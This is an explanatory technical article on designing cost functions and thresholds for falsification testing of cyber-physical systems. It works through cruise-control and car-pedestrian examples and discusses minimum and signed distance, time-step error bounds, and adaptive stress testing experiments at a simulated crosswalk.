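# Designing cost functions for falsification: minimum distance, robustness and the threshold that marks a counterexample

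## What falsification is and what its cost function must do

Falsification is a method of testing in which engineers search, usually in simulation, for circumstances that make a system break a safety requirement. They apply it to cyber-physical systems such as cars, aircraft and pacemakers, in which software and physical machinery interact over time. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a design is safe in all circumstances, but such proofs are hard to scale to a controller built on a large neural network or to a busy simulated road. Falsification needs only one concrete failure to show that the requirement does not hold. If the search finds none, engineers can be somewhat more confident that the system meets the requirement, but they have not proved it.

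Research groups have compared their falsification tools in a yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, since at least 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes eight entrants, whose test problems include a car's automatic transmission, the system that keeps an F-16 from hitting the ground, and a pacemaker. The tools search in very different ways, but they typically score each simulated run by how close it came to violating the requirement, and stop when they find one that does. Their success therefore depends heavily on how well the score is chosen.

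### From a disturbance to a counterexample

Suppose a car's cruise control must keep it at or below 100 km/h on a hilly road. The cruise control is the system under test. The tester cannot alter it, but can choose the slope of the road and the strength of the wind for each second of a two-minute drive. These choices form a disturbance trajectory, x. The simulator runs the drive and produces a state trajectory, s, here the car's position and speed at each moment. As long as the controller and the simulated world stay fixed, x determines s, so s = f(x), where f is the whole simulation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), by Corso, Moss and colleagues, uses this notation.

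The specification, ψ, is the requirement that the speed never exceeds 100 km/h. Every state trajectory either satisfies or violates ψ. A disturbance trajectory is a counterexample if the state trajectory it produces violates ψ. Here, a counterexample might be a strong headwind that drops away just as the car starts down a steep hill.

Falsification requires a specification that a finite run can violate. Corso and colleagues reserve the term "safety property" for a requirement that some bad event never happens, because a finite run can contain a bad event. No finite run can refute a requirement that something good eventually happens, with no deadline, since the good event might still come later.

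The simplest way to look for a counterexample is to draw disturbance trajectories at random and simulate each one. If one drive in a million ends in a violation, this takes a million simulations on average, or about 116 days on one machine at ten seconds each. Some industrial models take hours per simulation. Two of the ARCH-COMP tools cap each search at 1,500 runs, and with that cap random sampling would have about a 0.15% chance of finding a one-in-a-million failure. Trying every possibility is also infeasible, because even five possible slopes in each of 120 seconds give about 10^84 drives.

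Failures are also usually rare, because engineers tend to run these tests late in development, on systems that already work well. Elimelech (2026) notes that finding failures is especially hard when the controller under test is well trained. Random sampling also ignores most of the information each simulation produces. A drive that peaked at 99.8 km/h and one that never passed 70 both count as "no failure found", although the first is surely the better place to look next.

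### The cost and its threshold

A cost function c puts that lost information to use. It gives each run one number, and a lower number means a less safe run. The calculation has two steps, a simulation and then a scoring of the resulting state trajectory:

c(x) = c_state(f(x))

The search then looks for the disturbance trajectory x that makes c(x) as small as possible. Corso and colleagues attach a condition to the design of c. There must be a threshold ε such that

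c(x) ≥ ε if and only if f(x) satisfies ψ.

A run is therefore a counterexample exactly when its cost is below ε. Otherwise, the search can miss a real failure because a violating run has a cost of ε or more, or stop early and report a failure that never happened because a safe run has a cost below ε.

For the cruise control, one possible cost is the top speed of the drive with a minus sign in front, and ε is then −100. A drive that peaks at 97 km/h costs −97, which is above the threshold, and a drive that peaks at 101 costs −101, which is below it. Subtracting ε gives a tidier version:

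c(x) − ε = 100 − top speed

This quantity is the margin by which the car kept to the limit. It is zero or positive for every safe drive and negative for every counterexample, so its sign alone shows whether a drive is a counterexample. The subtraction shifts all costs by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

At a top speed of exactly 100 km/h, c(x) = ε = 0, so the drive satisfies both the requirement "at or below 100" and the condition c(x) ≥ ε. If the requirement were "below 100", the same drive would violate it but still satisfy c(x) ≥ ε, so the condition would have to be c(x) > ε.

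Two kinds of cost recur in this field. Miss distance is the smallest distance between two agents over a run. Robustness is a number computed from a requirement written in temporal logic, positive if the requirement holds and negative if the run violates it. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) works through a case similar to the cruise control, in which a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 during its first 20 seconds. In one run the car peaks at 119.6 within that window, for a cost of about +0.4. In another it reaches 120.2, for a cost of about −0.2. The car in the first run also exceeds 120, but shortly after the 20 seconds are up, so that run is a near miss and not a violation. The threshold marks violations of the specification as written, which may or may not capture what people mean by safe driving.

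### Separation and guidance

The condition on c and ε requires only separation, meaning that every violating run has a lower cost than every safe run, so that some threshold sorts them without error. Separation does not constrain how the costs of safe runs compare with one another. But the search sees only safe runs until it finds its first counterexample, so it also needs guidance, meaning that differences in cost among safe runs point towards failures. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes the cost function as providing this guidance, with a lower cost meaning that a run is closer to failure, which is more than the formal condition requires.

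A cost function can separate failures from safe runs perfectly and still give the optimiser no guidance. Suppose a run costs 0 if it violates the specification and 1 if it satisfies it, with the threshold ε set to 1. The threshold then classifies every run correctly. But every safe run costs the same, so until the optimiser finds a counterexample it receives 1 whatever it tries, and it could just as well have fixed its whole list of trials in advance.

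The opposite case turns up in practice. ATheNA, one of the ARCH-COMP tools, minimises a weighted average of robustness and a score that an engineer writes by hand. For the limit on the car's speed, the hand-written part carries 60% of the weight and rewards a high throttle and a low brake. It does not measure speed at all. For two requirements about gear changes, Khandait and colleagues list a weight of zero for robustness, so the hand-written score steers the entire search. Such a number may be an excellent guide, but nothing ties its sign to the specification, and the verdict has to come from a separate check of the run. (The competition's organisers make such a check in any case, on the input traces that entrants submit.)

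Even two costs that agree on every verdict, and on the order of all runs, can lead to different searches. Let g be any strictly increasing function. Then c(x) ≥ ε exactly when g(c(x)) ≥ g(ε), so replacing c by g(c) and ε by g(ε) changes no verdict. One transformation in use is −exp(−ρ), where ρ is the robustness. It caps the cost of very safe runs just below zero and moves the threshold from 0 to −1. (Corso and colleagues call this function convex, but it is concave.) For the cruise control the margin can stand in for ρ:

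| Top speed (km/h) | Verdict | Margin (ε = 0) | 0/1 indicator (ε = 1) | −exp(−margin) (ε = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | safe | 18 | 1 | −0.000000015 |
| 97 | safe | 3 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 99.8 | safe | 0.2 | 1 | −0.82 |
| 101 | violation | −1 | 0 | −2.72 |

All three costs separate counterexamples from safe drives, but the last one gives the two safest drives nearly equal values, which matters a good deal for some optimisers. Simulated annealing, a common choice, takes a random walk through the disturbance trajectories. It always accepts a step from x to a less costly x′, and it accepts a step to a costlier one with probability exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))), where β sets how strict the rule is. Take β = 1 and a step from the drive that peaked at 97 km/h back to the one that peaked at 82. With the plain margin, the cost rises by 15, and the walk accepts the step about three times in ten million.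 With the transformed cost, the rise is only 0.05, and the walk accepts the step 95% of the time, so it moves almost freely among drives that are far from the limit. Changing β can compensate for a change of units, say from km/h to metres per second, because that multiplies every difference by the same factor. It can't compensate for the exponential, which shrinks some differences much more than others.

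A strictly increasing transformation of the cost does not change the path of CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that some falsification software uses off the shelf, because CMA-ES uses only the ranks of its candidates. For simulated annealing, there is limited experimental evidence on the effect of scale. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) reports 100 annealing trials for each combination of system, formula and robustness measure. A semi-linear version of the measure seemed to converge to a minimum better than the original did, although its designers had not aimed for that. The two versions may also rank some runs differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of scale.

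### Three tasks for one cost

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks, which place different requirements on the cost function. The first, falsification, is to find any x for which f(x) violates ψ. The second, most-likely-failure analysis, is to find the counterexample with the highest probability density p(x) under a model of how disturbances occur in the real world. An engineer may care much more about a failure that takes only a gust of wind than about one that takes a hurricane. The third is to estimate the probability that the system fails when disturbances follow that model.

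The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, shares three authors with the survey and covers both falsification and failure probability estimation. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk, applies the book's methods to two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors can mislead the controller meant to keep them apart. The talk, too, treats the search for rare failures as an optimisation over simulated runs.

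A search for the most likely failure needs a cost that includes p(x). One way is to keep c(x) for safe runs and give each counterexample the cost −p(x), so that the likeliest failure has the lowest cost. This works if ε is zero, because safe runs then have costs of at least zero and counterexamples have negative costs. It fails with the first version of the cruise control cost, where ε was −100. A safe drive that peaks at 97 km/h would have a cost of −97 and a counterexample with a density of 0.01 would have a cost of −0.01, so minimising the cost would favour the safe drive. Subtracting ε from c(x) first avoids this by moving the threshold to zero.

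The other way is to minimise c(x) − λp(x), where the user picks the weight λ > 0. Corso and colleagues suggest that this may be easier to optimise, but zero no longer separates safe runs from counterexamples. Suppose a drive keeps to the limit with a margin of 0.2, its density is 0.05 and λ is 10. The combined cost is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is below zero even though the run is safe. Because the extra term can only lower the cost, real counterexamples stay below the threshold, but likely near misses may also fall below it. The search can therefore use the combined cost, provided that c alone determines whether a run is a counterexample.

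Separating failures from non-failures accurately matters most when estimating the probability of failure. This probability is the average, over disturbances drawn from p, of an indicator that equals 1 when c(x) < ε and 0 otherwise. When failures are rare, importance sampling draws disturbances from another distribution, q, which produces failures more often, and multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the oversampling. A cost function that guides the search well helps to find a good q, but a misplaced threshold directly biases the estimate. If one drive in 100,000 is a true failure, and a slightly generous ε also counts near misses that make up another ten in 100,000, the estimate is eleven times the true probability. In falsification, the same mistake only means that someone spends time examining a harmless run.

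### What the optimiser can see

Most of these methods treat the system under test as a black box because its inner workings are either unknown to the tester or too complex to reason about. In the simplest version, the optimiser submits a disturbance trajectory and receives only its cost, a single number, so the search cannot use any information about the run that the cost leaves out. The optimiser also has no derivatives to guide the search, and the cost usually has many local minima where it can get stuck. Some simulators also reveal the state at each step, which path-planning and reinforcement learning methods use to build a disturbance trajectory piece by piece.

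Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model as the optimiser and gave it more than the robustness value of each simulation. It also received the names of the inputs and outputs, the output signals over time, and the moment that determined the robustness value. On 14 of 21 ARCH-COMP specifications, their method needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools. On six specifications, it typically found a counterexample in the first simulation, before the model had received any robustness value.

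## A car passing a pedestrian: computing the minimum distance

Corso and colleagues note in their survey that engineers commonly use the miss distance as the cost when the requirement is that two agents never collide. To use it, a tester must choose which points to measure between, how often to measure, and where to put the threshold. With some choices of points and measurement frequency, no threshold can separate collisions from safe runs.

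*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph (11.17 m/s) while a pedestrian walks across its lane at 1.4 m/s. The disturbance trajectory sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings at each time step. Suppose the specification is that the car never touches the pedestrian. To keep the geometry simple, let the car be a rectangle 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, and the pedestrian a disc with a radius of 0.3 m.

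### The distance at one moment

Let p_x be how far the pedestrian's centre is ahead of the car's centre, and p_y how far it is to the side. We take both from the true positions in the simulation because the car's own estimates contain sensor errors, which can cause a collision but should not affect how we measure it.

The simplest measure is the centre distance, √(p_x² + p_y²). It takes no account of the size of either body.

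Clearance is the gap between the two outlines. The car extends 2.25 m ahead of its centre and 0.9 m to each side, so let

q_x = |p_x| − 2.25 and q_y = |p_y| − 0.9.

A positive q_x means that the pedestrian's centre is beyond the front or rear of the car, and a positive q_y means that it is beyond one of the sides. The distance from the car to the pedestrian's centre is then √(max(q_x, 0)² + max(q_y, 0)²). Subtracting the pedestrian's radius, and replacing any negative result with zero, gives

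clearance = max(√(max(q_x, 0)² + max(q_y, 0)²) − 0.3, 0).

Two cars, or a car and a wall, need a more general method. In *GPU-Accelerated Polygonal Signed Distance Functions for Real-Time Collision Avoidance*, Ga and Choi (2026) represent objects as convex polygons (shapes with straight edges and no dents). They compute the distance from every corner of each polygon to every edge of the other and take the smallest. This works because two separate convex polygons always have a pair of closest points that includes a corner.

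### The minimum over the run

A single moment of contact violates the specification, so the cost of a run is the smallest distance at any moment in it:

c(x) = min over t of d(t)

The cost function uses the minimum distance over the run rather than the average, because half a second of contact would barely change the average over ten seconds. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes metrics for a single scene from metrics for a whole scenario. Taking the minimum over time turns a scene metric into a scenario metric.

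A simulator records positions only at fixed time steps. AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.simulators.example_av_simulator package*, a public toy version of the crosswalk simulation, has a default step of 0.1 s. The table shows half a second of an invented run using that step. The pedestrian is walking out of the car's path, and the car does not brake.

| Time (s) | Pedestrian ahead of car's centre (m) | Pedestrian to the side (m) | Centre distance (m) | Clearance (m) |
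|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.83 | 0.82 | 4.90 | 2.28 |
| 0.1 | 3.72 | 0.96 | 3.84 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 2.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.52 | 1.70 | 0.32 |

The smallest recorded clearance is 0.04 m, at 0.3 s, when the pedestrian has just passed the front corner. The centre distance reaches its minimum one time step later, when the pedestrian is beside the car's doors and already moving away from its side.

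### Why centre distance cannot separate

In another run, the pedestrian stands 1.5 m to the side of the car's centre line as the car drives past. The smallest distance between their centres is 1.5 m, and the gap is 1.5 − 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.3 m, so the run is safe. In a further run, the car brakes too late and stops with the pedestrian's centre 2.4 m ahead of its own. Contact begins at 2.25 + 0.3 = 2.55 m, so the car has hit the pedestrian.

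The collision therefore has the higher cost. A threshold above 2.4 m marks both runs as counterexamples, and a threshold of 1.5 m or less marks neither. Any threshold in between marks the near miss as a counterexample but not the collision. These two bodies always touch when their centres are less than 1.2 m apart and never touch when they are more than about 2.7 m apart. At distances in between, whether they touch depends on the direction from one centre to the other.

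The AST Toolbox simulator has the same geometry with slightly different numbers. It registers a collision when the pedestrian is less than 2.5 m from the car lengthwise and less than 1.4 m from it sideways, so a pedestrian 2.4 m directly ahead counts as a collision but one 1.5 m to the side does not. To guide the search, AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward* uses the straight-line distance between the two position points at the end of a run without a collision. Using a separate measure for the search is sound because the box test alone determines whether a collision occurred.

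In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a real car on a track and measured distance from the car's centre, so the minimum distance stayed above zero even when the car hit a pedestrian dummy. Because the car is longer than it is wide, it could also violate their distance requirement when the dummy was at its side without nearly hitting the dummy.

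### Clearance and the threshold at zero

Clearance ranks the two runs correctly, with 0.3 m for the safe one and 0 for the collision. However, a run is a counterexample only if its cost is below ε, and clearance cannot be negative. With ε = 0, which seems the natural threshold, the search would therefore classify every collision as safe and continue.

One remedy is to change the inequality. *ReGentS* (2024), a method for generating dangerous driving scenarios, defines a collision as a distance of zero or less between the two bounding polygons. This works if the distance routine returns exactly zero for bodies in contact. Many routines iterate until they are within some tolerance of the answer, so they may return a tiny positive number instead. A small positive threshold, such as ε = 0.01 m, avoids this problem, but it also counts a pass with less than a centimetre to spare as a collision.

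The other remedy is signed distance, which continues below zero when the bodies overlap. Guthrie (2023), in *A Differentiable Signed Distance Representation for Continuous Collision Avoidance*, defines it as the distance between the bodies minus their penetration depth, which is the shortest move that would pull them apart. For the car and the pedestrian, it is

signed distance = √(max(q_x, 0)² + max(q_y, 0)²) + min(max(q_x, q_y), 0) − 0.3.

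The middle term matters only when the pedestrian's centre is inside the car's outline, and it then measures how far inside.

| Pedestrian's position | Contact? | Centre distance (m) | Clearance (m) | Signed distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m to the side | no | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.4 m ahead | yes | 2.4 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 1.5 m ahead | yes | 1.5 | 0 | −1.05 |

With signed distance, a threshold of ε = 0 distinguishes overlapping bodies from separate ones. The traffic simulation benchmarks *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) and *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) use the same rule, counting a collision when the signed distance turns negative. Bodies that touch without overlapping have a signed distance of exactly zero, so the rule would classify them as safe, but a simulation will almost never produce that case.

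Signed distance takes more work to compute. According to *A Ray Intersection Algorithm for Fast Growth Distance Computation Between Convex Sets* (2026), the usual approach combines the Gilbert–Johnson–Keerthi algorithm for the distance with the often slower Expanding Polytope Algorithm for the penetration depth. Finding the distance between convex shapes is a convex optimisation problem, so any local minimum is the true minimum. Finding the penetration depth is a non-convex problem and can have several local minima. For polygons, Ga and Choi avoid a general search by projecting both shapes onto a line at right angles to each edge. The shapes are apart if their projections are apart on any of these lines. Otherwise, the smallest overlap is the penetration depth.

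### When the simulator stops at contact

Signed distance also appears to rank collisions by depth of overlap, but much of this ranking disappears if the simulator ends the run at contact, which is common. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a method that uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure and ends a run as soon as it reaches a failure. The driving simulation package AutomotiveSimulator also has an option to end a run at the first collision.

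Suppose the car hits the pedestrian head-on at 11.17 m/s (25 mph). It travels 1.12 m per 0.1 s step, so the first recorded overlap can come anywhere from 0 to 1.12 m after first contact. The signed distance at that step is therefore between 0 and −1.12 m, and where it falls in that range depends on the timing of the steps, not on how severe the crash is. Letting the simulated car drive on through the pedestrian would not help, because every hit along the centre line would then reach −1.2 m regardless of the car's speed.

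A tester who wants to rank collisions by severity can use the speed of impact instead. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) assigns strongly negative values to high-speed collisions and values just below zero to glancing ones. The glancing collisions are useful to designers because they lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

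Some physics engines never let bodies overlap. *Convex Collision-Free Regions* (2026) describes methods that guarantee a small separation between bodies to make this reliable. In such a simulator, signed distance has the same defect as clearance, because it stays slightly above zero even in a violent crash. The threshold then has to be larger than the guaranteed separation, or collisions have to be identified from the simulator's record of contacts.

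### Between two time steps

In the invented run in the first table, the front corner of the car clips the pedestrian. About 0.03 s after the sample at 0.2 s, the pedestrian's centre is 2.28 m ahead and 1.14 m to the side, and the signed distance is −0.06 m. The contact ends before the next sample, so the smallest clearance in the table is 0.04 m and the run looks like a near miss.

A car 4.5 m long that moves 1.12 m per step cannot jump over a pedestrian, but its corner can easily clip one between two samples and go undetected. Video game programmers call an extreme form of this tunnelling, in which a fast bullet is in front of a thin wall at one step and behind it at the next.

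A bound on speed limits the size of the error. Let v be the highest speed at which any point of the car can move relative to any point of the pedestrian. In a time τ, the signed distance can then change by at most vτ. Let t* be the moment when it is truly smallest. With samples Δt apart, the nearest one is at most Δt/2 from t*, so the signed distance there is at most vΔt/2 above the true minimum. The smallest of all the samples can't be higher than that one. Therefore

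true minimum ≥ sampled minimum − vΔt/2.

The car and the pedestrian move at right angles, so their relative speed is v = √(11.17² + 1.4²) = 11.26 m/s. The error in the minimum distance is at most 0.56 m with steps of 0.1 s and 0.28 m with steps of 0.05 s. If the car is turning at 0.3 radians per second, its corners move up to 0.73 m/s faster than its centre, which raises the bound for 0.1 s steps to 0.60 m. Adding more pedestrians does not change the bound, because the smallest of several distances cannot change faster than the fastest-changing one. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) uses the same property of minima and maxima to prove that small changes in a signal cause only limited changes in robustness.

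A tester can therefore catch every collision by raising ε from 0 to vΔt/2. With steps of 0.1 s, any run that contains a collision has a sampled minimum below 0.56 m. But so do many safe runs, including the one in which the car passes a standing pedestrian with 0.3 m to spare. The samples really support three verdicts:

| Sampled minimum of signed distance (Δt = 0.1 s) | What follows |
|---|---|
| below 0 | certain collision |
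| from 0 to 0.56 m | undecided |
| 0.56 m or more | certainly no collision |

Halving the step settles both doubtful runs. The standing pedestrian's 0.3 m is now above the bound of 0.28 m, so that run is safe. In the run with the clipped corner, the new sample at 0.25 s has a signed distance of −0.03 m, so the collision is certain. The bound covers the worst case, and the actual error in that run was only 0.10 m. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 cm by shortening the step would require steps of 1.8 milliseconds, about 56 times as many as the original step size needed. Neither the bound nor a finer step shows whether the simulated positions match those of a real car.

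Checking the whole interval between samples is often cheaper. Continuous collision detection, as *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection* (2020) explains, finds any collision within a step, often by assuming straight-line motion and solving a low-degree polynomial. At the 0.2 s sample, the pedestrian's centre is 0.35 m ahead of the car's front corner and 0.20 m further to the side. Contact with the corner begins when the distance between them equals the pedestrian's radius:

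(0.35 − 11.17τ)² + (0.20 + 1.4τ)² = 0.3²

The smaller solution, τ = 0.013 s, is the time of impact. The calculation uses only the positions and velocities at one sample and assumes that both agents keep a constant velocity until the next, so it needs no extra simulation.

In work on motion planning, Guthrie compares the regions that the two bodies sweep through during a step. For a body that moves in a straight line without rotating, this region is the convex hull of its first and last positions, the shape of a rubber band stretched around both. For a turning vehicle, Guthrie enlarges the hull to cover the curve. If the two regions don't overlap, the bodies don't collide during that step. The test can raise false alarms, because a car and a pedestrian can cross the same spot at different moments within one step, but shorter steps produce fewer of them.

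A speed bound can also show which parts of a run need close inspection. *True Rigidity* (2016) describes conservative advancement, a method that Brian Mirtich pioneered for simulating rigid bodies. It uses the current distance and a bound on the motion to calculate how far the simulation can safely jump ahead. With 20 m of clearance and a relative speed of at most 11.26 m/s, contact is impossible for the next 1.7 seconds, so the distance needs to be checked at short intervals only in the last moments of the approach.

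### Contact or a required margin

A 0.56 m threshold that allows for time steps and a 1 m threshold required by a safety rule have different purposes, though they may look alike in the code. The 0.56 m threshold is used to check that the car never touches the pedestrian, and a run below it is only a possible violation. The 1 m threshold is used to check that the car always stays at least 1 m away. Under that rule, the pass with 0.3 m to spare is a real counterexample, even though the car doesn't touch the pedestrian. An estimate of how often the car comes within 1 m of someone is also not an estimate of how often it hits someone.

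The safety margin and the allowance for motion between samples add up. To catch every breach of a 1 m margin with steps of 0.1 s, the threshold on the sampled minimum has to be 1.56 m. A run that keeps 1 m at every sample has a true minimum of at least 0.44 m, so it cannot include a collision. Ga and Choi use a single positive margin in their robot controller to prevent contact and to allow for modelling errors and motion between samples. This makes sense for a controller, which only has to stay safe, but a tester who merges the allowances in this way can no longer tell which counterexamples are breaches and which are artefacts of the time step.

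Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, use both a contact threshold and a margin. To train a driving system, they score each candidate speed by how close the car would come to other road users. The score is 0 at a distance of 0.1 m or less, which they treat as a collision, and 1 at 1 m or more, which they treat as completely safe. It rises linearly in between, so a gap of 0.3 m scores 0.22. As a falsification cost, this score would separate collisions from other passes well enough, but it would guide the optimiser poorly at the start of a search. Passes at 2 m and 20 m both score 1, so the score would not steer the optimiser towards the closer pass, which is the more promising one.

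### One instant sets the cost

Plain signed distance has no such ceiling, but its minimum over a run still comes from one moment. Suppose the car passes one pedestrian on its left with a gap of 0.8 m and, two seconds later, another on its right with a gap of 0.9 m. The cost is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the second gap were 0.81 m or 5 m. The cost also doesn't depend on speed, so passes at walking pace and at 25 mph have the same cost if the gap is the same, although the faster one leaves far less time to react.

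Suppose the tester adds a crosswind that pushes the car θ metres to the right. The gaps become 0.8 + θ and 0.9 − θ, and the cost is the smaller of them. It rises with θ until the gaps are equal, at θ = 0.05, and then falls. The cost has no derivative at this sharp peak, because the time at which the minimum distance occurs jumps by two seconds. An optimiser that starts at θ = 0 and always moves downhill will push the car to the left until it hits the first pedestrian. It will never find the collision with the second, which lies on the other side of the peak.

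Methods that estimate slopes or fit a smooth curve to past results have particular trouble with a non-smooth cost. The minimum can be replaced with a smooth approximation, such as −(1/k) ln Σ exp(−k d(t)), where the sum runs over all samples and a larger k follows the true minimum more closely. Every sample then has some influence on the cost. But the approximation is never above the true minimum and can be as much as ln(N)/k below it for N samples. With 100 samples and k = 10 per metre, the difference can reach 0.46 m, which is enough to give some safe runs a negative cost, so the exact minimum is still needed to judge whether a run is a counterexample.

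## The crosswalk experiments: how much distance helps the search

In their crosswalk simulation, Koren and colleagues used distance only to rank the runs in which nobody was hit. They measured it at the end of each run, not at the closest approach. Two of them later tried the search without a distance term. The two studies give some idea of how much distance helps the search, but they are less directly comparable than they look.

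### The driver, the sensors and the pedestrian

The system under test is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a simulated car a safe distance behind the car ahead. Here its target speed is 25 mph on an empty road, and it treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead, so it normally stops at the crosswalk. It ignores anyone who has not yet stepped off the kerb. Koren and colleagues knew this made the driver unsafe and wanted to show that a search could expose bad behaviour.

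The car observes pedestrians through noisy sensors, and a filter smooths the readings before the driver model uses them. At every time step, the search chooses six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration, two of the error in the car's reading of position, and two of the error in its reading of velocity. A run of 100 steps with one pedestrian therefore has a disturbance trajectory of 600 numbers. A probability model treats each number as ordinarily following a normal distribution with a mean of zero, so the expected pedestrian walks at a constant velocity and the expected sensor makes no errors.

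The experiments use three scenarios. In the first, a pedestrian starts 2 m from the centre of the car's lane. In the second, the pedestrian starts 4 m away. The third has two pedestrians, who start 2 m and 5 m away on opposite sides.

### Adaptive stress testing

If the search may choose any disturbance at all, it will find failures easily, because a simulated pedestrian can always run at the car. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the similar example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. Such failures are possible but may be too unlikely to matter. Adaptive stress testing (AST), which began as a way to test an aircraft collision avoidance system, therefore looks for the most likely failure:

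maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(x_T | s_T), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Here p(x_t | s_t) is the probability density of the disturbance at step t, given the state at that step.

AST searches with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a high total reward. At each step, the agent picks a disturbance, the simulator moves forward one step, and the agent receives a reward. The agent needs no information about how the driver model works.

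The likelihood of a run is a product of probabilities, so if each step earns a reward of log p(x_t | s_t), these rewards add up to the log-likelihood of the run. Lee and colleagues add a fixed reward for a failure and, when a run ends without one, subtract a distance that indicates how close it came to failing. A large constant could replace the distance, but they argue that using the distance can greatly speed up the search.

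Koren and colleagues compared two kinds of agent, one using Monte Carlo tree search and the other deep reinforcement learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried. At each fork it adds a bonus to the average result of rarely tried branches, then takes the branch with the highest total. Beyond the edge of the tree, it completes the run at random. In this study it chose seeds for a random number generator, which then produced the disturbances, so it could not change one number without changing the rest. The deep reinforcement learning agent trained a neural network that receives the relative position and velocity of the car and each pedestrian and outputs a distribution from which to draw the next disturbances.

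### What a collision and a miss are worth

The reward at each step of the crosswalk simulation is

- 0 if the car hits a pedestrian, which ends the run;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × distance if time runs out without a collision, where distance is in metres from the car to the closest pedestrian;
- −log(1 + M) at every other step.

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a disturbance is. For independent disturbances x₁ to x₆ with standard deviations σ₁ to σ₆, it is √((x₁/σ₁)² + … + (x₆/σ₆)²). A step in which nothing unexpected happens has M = 0 and a cost of 0, and a step with M = 2 has a cost of about 1.1.

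A run that ends with the pedestrian 3 m away earns −10,000 − 3,000 = −13,000, and one that ends 20 m away earns −10,000 − 20,000 = −30,000, in each case minus the small step penalties. The collisions that the agents found earned far more:

| Scenario | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Tree search, with sensor noise set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, from 2 m | −62 | −131 | −71 |
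| One pedestrian, from 4 m | −1.7 | −38 | −15 |
| Two pedestrians | −52 | −161 | −104 |

Reversing the sign turns the total reward into a cost, and a threshold of ε = 10,000 separates these collisions from all safe runs. A collision after 100 steps would reach that threshold only if its step penalties averaged 100, which corresponds to an M of about e^100. The simulator's collision check and the constant of 10,000 alone create this separation, and distance only guides the search.

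Likelihood hardly affects the search until the agent finds a collision. The two agents' collisions in the first scenario differ by 69 points, which is equivalent to a difference of only 7 cm in distance at the end of an unsuccessful run.

If the six disturbances are drawn at random from the probability model, M averages about 2.4 and the penalty about 1.2 per step. Fifty steps of ordinary noise therefore lower the score by about 60, almost as much as in the collision that scored −62. A run with no disturbances gets the best possible score, and it is the most likely single run but not a typical one. Tree search drew its disturbances at random and had trouble getting the noise down to zero, which explains much of its deficit.

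Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulation steps as tree search. Deep reinforcement learning used about 800,000 steps in each of the first two scenarios and a million in the third. Their figures for tree search are 491 million, 1.85 million and 1.61 billion, but each is an average over 100 searches, multiplied by 100 to allow for the unreliability of a single search. An average tree search took 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps to reach its first collision, so in the second scenario, with the 4 m start, it needed far fewer steps than deep reinforcement learning. Both agents used the distance term, so we can't tell from these figures how much the term helped. Koren and colleagues say that it led to faster convergence but give no results without it.

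### Distance at the end of the run

Suppose a run lasts ten seconds. After three seconds the car passes a pedestrian whose centre is 1.5 m to its side, leaving a gap of 0.3 m. The car drives on at 11.17 m/s while the pedestrian walks away, and they are about 79 m apart when the run ends, so the reward is about −89,000. In another run the car stops 5 m short of a pedestrian who stays in the road, and the reward is −15,000. The search therefore ranks the uneventful stop far above the near miss. If the reward used the smallest distance over the run instead of the final distance, it would be −11,500 for the near miss and −15,000 for the stop, and the near miss would rank first.

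The final distance is convenient because the simulator can compute it from the last state alone. How close the car came earlier in the run can't be computed from the final positions, but the simulator can keep track of it by storing the smallest distance so far as part of its state.

End-of-run distance may still guide the search reasonably well at this crosswalk. It penalises runs that end with the car far from the pedestrian, and one way to keep the car nearby is to keep the pedestrian in front of it. This measure would be a poor choice for two vehicles that pass each other at speed, since they are always far apart a few seconds later.

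### Adding likelihood without losing failures

Corso and colleagues list a likelihood cost for AST in addition to the two described earlier. Giving each counterexample the cost −p(x) ranks failures ahead of non-failures when ε = 0, but over long runs it hardly helps the search move from one failure to a more likely one. In a crosswalk run of 100 steps, a typical draw from the probability model has a density about 10^130 times lower than the run with no disturbances, so the costs of nearly all failures are practically zero compared with that of the most likely conceivable failure.

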